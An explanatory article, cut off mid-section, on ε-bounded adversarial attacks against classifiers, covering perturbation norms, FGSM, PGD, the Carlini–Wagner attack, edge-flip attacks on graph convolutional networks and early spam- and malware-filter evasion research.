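# Imperceptible adversarial attacks as ε-bounded optimisation, on graph neural networks and other models

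## What is an ε-bounded adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input or training data that causes the model to make a mistake. Most research limits the attacker to small changes, with a maximum size written ε (epsilon). Finding an attack then becomes an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the change no larger than ε that most increases the model's error. Researchers developed this formulation largely on images and later extended it to graphs, text, speech and malware.

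Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then raised or lowered each number in the image by 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. According to the paper, 0.007 matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to its own scale. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the change as even smaller, too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store.

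### The optimisation problem

A classifier is a function f that turns an input x into one score per class, and its label for x is the class with the highest score. Neural networks usually pass their raw scores, the logits, through a softmax function, which converts them into probabilities that are positive and sum to one. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the panda photograph, the loss was about 0.55 before the attack. After the attack, the probability of "panda" was at most 0.7%, so the loss was above 4.9.

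A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. For an image, this gradient has one number for each value in the image. To raise the loss, the attacker brightens the value if its number is positive and darkens it if the number is negative.

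The attacker also needs a rule about which changes count. The perturbation δ is the change itself, a list of numbers as long as the input, and the perturbation set contains every δ that the rule allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the choice of this set as the first step towards any guarantee of robustness, because a model can only be robust against changes that someone has specified. With the most common kind of set, the attack on a single input is:

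maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The original input x is made up of n numbers, and the model receives x + δ. The norm ‖δ‖p measures the overall size of the change as a single number, which can be at most the budget ε. The subscript p identifies which norm is used. The last condition keeps the result a valid input. For example, if pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), they must stay in that range. The attack does not change the weights of f. A related form, which Chan (2020) lists as the minimum distance attack, fixes the wrong label and looks for the smallest δ that produces it.

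The validity condition permits any pixel value between 0 and 255, but an image file stores only whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve the continuous problem first and then round the result. Rounding rarely breaks an attack that changes pixels by a tenth of their range. Their attacks make much smaller changes, so they sometimes have to repair the rounded image by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

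Many small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a weighted sum of n inputs. Suppose the attacker shifts each input by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then increases the sum, and if the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. The effect is proportional to n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the sum increases by 9.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the sum by less than 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and cite the success of their one-step attack as evidence.

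### Measuring the size of a change

For p ≥ 1, the norm is ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). Nearly all papers use one of four measures. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates the sum, which gives the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the entries that changed (it is not a true norm, since doubling δ leaves the count the same).

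A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. The table gives the size of two very different changes to such an image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1.73 |
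| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ0 | Number of changed values | 3,072 | 3 |

The single white pixel and the faint shift across the whole image are almost the same size under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the pixel change is 32 times as large as the shift, and under ℓ0 it is about a thousand times smaller. The norm therefore determines what kind of attack the budget permits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by up to 8/255 each, reaching an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74. With an ℓ0 budget of 3, the attacker can change at most three values, but by any amount.

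Budgets in different papers can be confusing to compare because the papers use different units and scales. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. In an earlier attack that they discuss, each colour value is counted separately, so the same change counts as 3. A budget of 0.031 on values between 0 and 1 is about 8 on values between 0 and 255, and the 0.007 in the panda example refers to GoogLeNet's internal scale. Budgets also vary with the data. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full range, on the grounds that those images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm is a perfect measure of what people notice.

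### Why a higher loss is not the same as an error

The formula above maximises a loss rather than the classification error because the error has no useful gradient. On a single input, the error is 1 if the label is wrong, as the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. As δ varies, the error is constant except for jumps where the label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy varies smoothly, so the attacker can use its gradient to choose how to change δ.

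Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that substituting cross-entropy for classification error is sound for training but not for attacks. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so minimising it during training also limits the error. An attacker maximises cross-entropy instead, and raising an upper bound does not by itself increase the error.

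Their example can be illustrated with ten classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation leaves the model with a probability of 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on the second and 0.10 on each of the others. The predicted label is still correct, though barely, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to the second, so the predicted label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who ranks the two by cross-entropy would keep the first perturbation, even though only the second changes the label. This cannot happen with just two classes, since any probability that leaves the correct class must go to the other one. With more classes, the loss can rise further without causing an error.

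The attacker can instead minimise the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The input is misclassified when the margin is below zero. Robey and colleagues have the attacker take each wrong class in turn, push its score as far above the correct class's score as the budget allows, and keep the best result. They prove that this problem is equivalent to the original one. If the best perturbation cannot bring the margin below zero, the perturbation set contains no adversarial example (ties aside). The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true optimum, which gradient methods on a neural network do not guarantee. The choice of objective still matters in practice. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives and reported a threefold difference in attack quality between the best and the worst. The one they found most effective compares logits in this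 way.

Cross-entropy can still produce successful attacks, such as the panda attack, which used the gradient of the training loss. The objection matters mainly when an attack fails, because an error may still exist within the budget even if maximising cross-entropy doesn't find one.

### Kinds of attack

The panda attack was an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker altered only the input to a model that was already trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model makes errors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of web repositories that collect malware samples for training detectors, where an attacker can submit doctored samples. Poisoning is usually harder to compute because every candidate change to the data leads to a differently trained model, so the attacker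 has one optimisation problem nested inside another.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, which is the case the formula above describes. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong class t, so the attacker minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. A fraudster who wants a credit model to return "reliable customer" needs a targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack is a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the one that needs the smallest change. Success rates for the two kinds are therefore not comparable, because an untargeted attack on a ten-class model can succeed with any of nine classes.

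Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The black-box setting is more common outside the laboratory, but white-box results are more informative about the model, because a defence that works only while its details are secret may fail once they leak.

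A black-box attacker can still use a white-box attack by training a surrogate model, a stand-in that does a similar job, running the attack on it and submitting the resulting inputs to the real model. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST between an ordinary network and one they had trained partly on adversarial examples. The percentages are error rates.

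| Network on which they made the examples | Ordinary network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Second network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Examples made on the second network transferred only partially to the ordinary one, causing 40.9% error, less than half of what a direct attack caused. More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that examples made on the ordinary network caused slightly more error on the second network than examples made with full knowledge of it. A white-box attacker could also use these transferred examples, so the one-step attack cannot have found the worst case for the second network.

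### The same problem on a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link them, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. It can be described by two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge links two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of features per node. In a citation graph, for instance, a paper's row can have a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in the paper. In node classification, the model sees the whole graph and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the labels of the rest. Cora, a citation network often used in this literature, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links, 1,433 features and seven topics. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained on 20 labels per topic.

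Their graph convolutional network (GCN) became the usual victim of attacks on graphs. Each layer computes

H′ = σ(D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W)

where H holds the current description of every node (X, in the first layer) and H′ the new one. Ã is A with an added link from each node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own description. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of degrees, the number of links at each node. Multiplying by it on both sides gives the description of neighbour j a weight of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) in the new description of node i, which makes the sum close to an average over the neighbourhood. W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With two such layers, a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

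The averaging accounts for much of the GCN's accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a score of 0.80 for a two-layer GCN and 0.56 for a two-layer network that uses the same features without the edges. An attacker can also exploit the averaging. Suppose a paper has two neighbours, and all three have degree 3 counting self-links. The paper and its neighbours each have a weight of 1/3 in the average. If the attacker adds one false citation linking the paper to an unrelated paper that also had degree 3, the unrelated paper gets a weight of 1/4, the same as the first paper's own features now have.

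The entries of a graph's adjacency matrix A, however, are 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change is a flip, which adds or removes an edge. An ℓ∞ budget is useless here because it rules out every change if it is below 1 and lets the attacker rewrite the entire graph if it is 1. The natural measure is the number of flips. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) limits the total number of flipped edges and binary features to a budget Δ. On 0/1 data, this count is both the ℓ0 and the ℓ1 size of the change.

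Two of the distinctions above are less clear for graphs. A GCN usually trains on the same graph that holds the nodes it must classify, so a change to the graph often changes the training data too. Zügner and colleagues therefore regard poisoning as the more realistic case. Some graph papers also call an attack "targeted" when it aims at one chosen node, regardless of which wrong class the model predicts. A clearer name is a local attack, as opposed to a global attack, which uses one budget to lower accuracy over many nodes.

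A budget that counts flips is easy to state, but it makes the search for an attack hard. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes that an attacker could flip, so a budget of five flips allows about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations. An attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find promising entries of A, but the gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and each flip changes an entry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

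## Where did the formulation come from?

Researchers attacked classifiers by changing words in emails before they attacked them by changing pixels. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces such attacks back to a study of spam filters, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). Many filters of the time used naive Bayes, which gives each word a number (positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail), adds the numbers up and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words common in legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold.

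Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to every change and looked for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that would get a message past the spam filter, which they called the minimum cost camouflage. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but if each added word has the same cost, the spammer can solve it by adding the most innocent words first. Their model also contained a budget, because a delivered message was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost one, so adding more than 20 words was not worthwhile. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

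In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Their attacker submits messages and sees only whether the filter blocks them. They measured each message's weighted ℓ1 distance from the message the spammer would ideally send, which is the weighted sum of the absolute differences between their features. With equal weights and features that record only whether a word is present, this distance counts the changed words, just as Δ counts edge flips on a graph. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words available, and more than half of the attacks came within 17% of the optimal distance. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attack never got started. The median attack needed at least 9,000 queries.

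### Gradient attacks under a distance limit

Spam filters of this kind are linear, and some researchers suspected that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov of a detector for malicious PDF files. The detector used a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which scores a file by its similarity to selected training examples. The strongest evasion strategy Šrndić and Laskov could think of worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed this to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy suited linear classifiers, so its failure revealed little about attacks designed for nonlinear ones.

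Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed such an attack. Their classifier computes a score g(x) that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves:

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

This is the fixed-budget problem from the previous section, except that the attacker minimises a score instead of maximising a loss. The attacker takes small steps against the gradient of g and, if a step goes beyond the distance limit, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues continued after g became negative, using the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They did this because a defender could catch a file that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

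They first attacked a linear SVM that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The ℓ1 budget allowed a total change equal to turning about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. The SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one. For PDF files, the features were counts of keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts, and d_max limited the number of added keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An attacker who had only a surrogate model, trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled, did nearly as well.

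The nonlinear SVM was harder to evade than the linear one, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either. The networks' apparent robustness was partly a failure of the search, because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that pulls the file towards regions with many legitimate examples, which allowed the search to find evasions.

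These budgets represented the attacker's effort, or how much of a message or file could change before it stopped serving its purpose. None of them was based on human perception.

### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at a similar problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* without considering spammers. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network relabel it. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible.

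They wrote the problem with f as a function that returns a label, l as the wrong label they wanted, and r as the perturbation:

minimise ‖r‖₂ over r, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Like the classification error, the condition f(x + r) = l has no useful gradient, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in l:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) over r, subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

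The penalty weight c sets how much the size of the change matters relative to the loss. They solved the optimisation problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves while keeping every pixel value within its range. They repeated this for different values of c and kept one that gave the label l with a small change. Since c multiplies the size of the change, a larger c gives a smaller change, so the closest adversarial example should come from the largest c that still produces l, although they describe searching for the minimum c.

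The method would find the exact minimum distance if the loss were convex, meaning that it had a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the distances the method found are upper bounds, and a closer adversarial example may exist.

For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, or the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, 0.0065 is about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the published examples "ostrich".

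They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST. Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of both a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of a change than on its size, so testing a model with random noise is a poor way to measure how well it resists an attacker who can optimise.

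### Whether the examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues then fed the examples made on one MNIST model to the others. Three models were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and one was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The table gives the error rate of each model.

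| Examples made on | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong decay | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
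| Network, 100 units | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| (Gaussian noise) | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |

Some of these error rates are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. The linear classifier with strong decay got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so its 22.7% error on examples from the weak-decay classifier shows almost no transfer. The highest rates mostly come from the two rows with the largest distortions. The two networks give better evidence because they made no errors on the unaltered images or under noise of 0.1, yet smaller adversarial changes made on one network caused errors of 6.6% and 20.3% on the other.

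Transfer could also arise because the models learned from the same images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Examples made on the first network caused only 5.9% error on the second, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size. When they scaled up the same changes from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The smallest change that fools one model is therefore unlikely to fool another, but a larger change in the same direction often does.

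Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for any of this. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational. Adversarial examples would then occupy tiny regions near almost every image but rarely appear in a test set.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculates a limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change to its input. Multiplying the limits for the eight layers gives a worst-case factor of about 790,000 for the whole network. A small enough factor would prove that adversarial examples don't exist, but a large one does not prove that they do.

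### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and Szegedy, both authors of that paper, proposed a simpler account a year later with Shlens in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the cause is that networks are too linear, where earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. For a linear score w·x, where many small shifts add up, the best attack has an exact form. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, then

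w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The two sides are equal when δ = ε·sign(w), so no other change within the budget can shift the score further. Here sign(w) replaces each positive weight with +1 and each negative weight with −1.

If a colour image has 3,072 values, each weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and the optimal change shifts the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.017. The optimal shift is about 55 times that standard deviation, a ratio equal to √3,072. The ratio grows with the number of inputs, n, because the optimal shift grows in proportion to n and the random shift only in proportion to √n.

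Other norms lead to different attacks on the same linear score. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change is proportional to w. Under an ℓ1 budget, it alters only the input with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues saw this with their linear malware detector, where the attack kept adding one keyword, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next.

A neural network is not linear, but near a given image its loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

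L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + ∇ₓL·δ

The input gradient ∇ₓL now plays the part of w, so the best change under an ℓ∞ budget is

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example. It needs one gradient, whereas L-BFGS needs many for each value of c. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls, so FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

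The table gives results on ten-class problems. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, and in a maxout network each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear (softmax) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

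The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with a budget such as 8/255 on raw pixels. The MNIST budget is large, since changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a distortion of 0.25, about four times what Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their networks on every image. FGSM is fast partly because it uses more of the budget than necessary, and it still failed to fool the maxout network on a tenth of the images.

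Goodfellow and colleagues found further evidence for linearity when they moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction. The logits changed in nearly straight lines and the labels were wrong over wide stretches, which is hard to reconcile with adversarial examples lying in tiny pockets. Linearity could also explain transfer, since models that learn similar weights are vulnerable in similar directions. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only near learned points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not account for all shared errors.

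### Objections to the linear explanation

The derivation shows how far an attacker can move a score, but a shift of 0.96 changes the label only if the score was within 0.96 of the threshold. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states this condition in terms of ℓ2 distance: a linear classifier has adversarial examples close to x when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, which high dimension makes possible but does not ensure.

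Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also found the formal argument unconvincing. They constructed classes of images on which linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples, and observed that adversarial examples for logistic regression on 3s and 7s look very different from those for GoogLeNet. They proposed instead that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and that a classifier's boundary can separate the training images correctly while lying at a slight tilt to this sheet, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. For linear models, they linked strong tilting to overfitting and found that heavy regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) reduced the tilting.

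Later iterative attacks work better than FGSM, which is a further difficulty for the linear explanation. If the loss were linear within the budget, a single FGSM step would already be optimal. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes the improvement as a sign that local nonlinearity matters. This is a strong objection to linearity as a complete explanation but a weaker one to linearity as an approximation, because each step of an iterative attack still relies on a gradient.

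The linear approximation has held up better. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reviews proofs that networks with random weights are approximately linear and that their inputs usually lie close to a decision boundary, although these proofs cover only untrained networks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses a linear approximation at the original image to choose which wrong class to target.

Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the effect of robust training on overlap, so it remains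 open whether overlap makes full-sized networks vulnerable. An attacker using FGSM doesn't need to know the cause, because the method requires only a gradient that points in a useful direction.

### How minimum distance and fixed budget relate

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a given outcome, while Biggio and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues searched for the most damaging change within a fixed distance. For untargeted attacks solved exactly under the same norm, the two approaches give the same information about which inputs are vulnerable. Let ρ(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel x, with ρ(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. An attack with budget ε can succeed exactly when ρ(x) ≤ ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with ρ(x) > ε.

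Suppose five images have minimum distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can fool the first three, so robust accuracy is 40%. It would be 80% at a budget of 0.015 and 20% at 0.06. The average minimum distance can mislead, because here it is 0.038, which is above 0.031 even though most of the images can be fooled at that budget. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, in what they call a security evaluation curve. They used one to test a robot's vision system with a defence that rejected unusual inputs, and found that the defence helped only against small perturbations.

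For a linear classifier with two classes and its threshold at zero, each calculation takes one line. With the weights from the earlier example, an image with a score of 0.5 has an ℓ∞ minimum distance of 0.5/30.72, or about 0.016, which is within 8/255. The fixed-budget calculation gives the same answer, since the available shift of 0.96 exceeds 0.5. For a neural network, an imperfect search can make either result wrong. If an attack on the third image above found nothing closer than 0.035, when the true minimum is 0.03, the measured robust accuracy at 0.031 would be 60% instead of 40%.

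A minimum-distance attack stops at the decision boundary, where a small change to the model can make it classify the example correctly again. A fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary and usually produces a more confident error, which is also more likely to transfer to other models. Biggio and Roli conclude that minimum distances are suited to studying a model's sensitivity, and fixed budgets to assessing its security. Finding the minimum distance ρ(x) covers every budget at once, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new ε. However, a fixed budget is easier to use in training, and Mądry and colleagues later built their min-max problem around it, with the attack as the inner maximisation.

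## How is the worst perturbation found when inputs are continuous?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole budget in one step, which works only to the extent that the loss is close to linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can account for curvature in the loss. It is the usual attack for testing image classifiers. The method is called descent, even though the attacker wants to increase the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

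### Projected gradient descent

With an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point whose every value lies within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
3. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
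4. Clip the values to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random point and keep the most damaging result of all the runs.

Steps 2 and 3 are often written as one formula, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)))

A pixel with an original value of 0.50 and a budget of 0.03 can lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53. In this example, the step size is 0.02, the random start puts the pixel at 0.49, and the gradient is positive at every step.

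| Step | Value before | Value after moving by α | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Clipping makes no difference here, but it would for a pixel that starts at 0.99, because the budget would allow it to reach 1.02, above the valid maximum of 1.

An ℓ∞ projection clips each value separately, but an ℓ2 projection scales down the whole perturbation. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the budget is 0.25, the attacker multiplies both entries by 0.25/0.5 and gets (0.15, 0.20), which halves the length and keeps the direction. An ℓ∞ projection with the same budget would give (0.25, 0.25), which changes the direction. Under ℓ2, the attacker also steps along the gradient, scaled to length α, instead of along its sign.

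Adding steps or restarts makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01 to attack an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
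| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the permitted range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. A hundred steps are enough to cross it. The strongest attack in the table uses 2,000 gradients per image and finds errors on 6.3 percentage points more of the images than FGSM, which uses one.

### What 100,000 random starts found

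PGD can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the box. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attack.

The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and their directions from the original image were nearly perpendicular to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

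Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack (one that uses only gradients) will find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. The experiment supports the first claim, because some of the 100,000 runs should have ended at much higher losses if gradient methods could easily reach them.

This evidence falls short of a proof, as they acknowledge, because every run could have missed an isolated peak. If the starting points that lead to some high peak fill a millionth of the box, 100,000 random starts all miss it about 90% of the time. The fraction could be far smaller, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a region half as wide as the box in each of those dimensions fills about 10⁻²³⁶ of the box's volume. The experiment also covered only five images, and every run used the same method and loss.

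A levelled-off loss doesn't show that a model is robust, either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, to resist attack. Networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished them better.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

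A year before that conjecture, Carlini and Wagner had built a slower and more precise attack on the minimum-distance problem. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, and replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Their penalty g is a margin loss. With Zᵢ for the logit of class i,

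g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class has the highest logit and negative once the target does. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling when the target's logit matches the highest of the others, and from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the next highest by κ, so the model misclassifies the input with more confidence.

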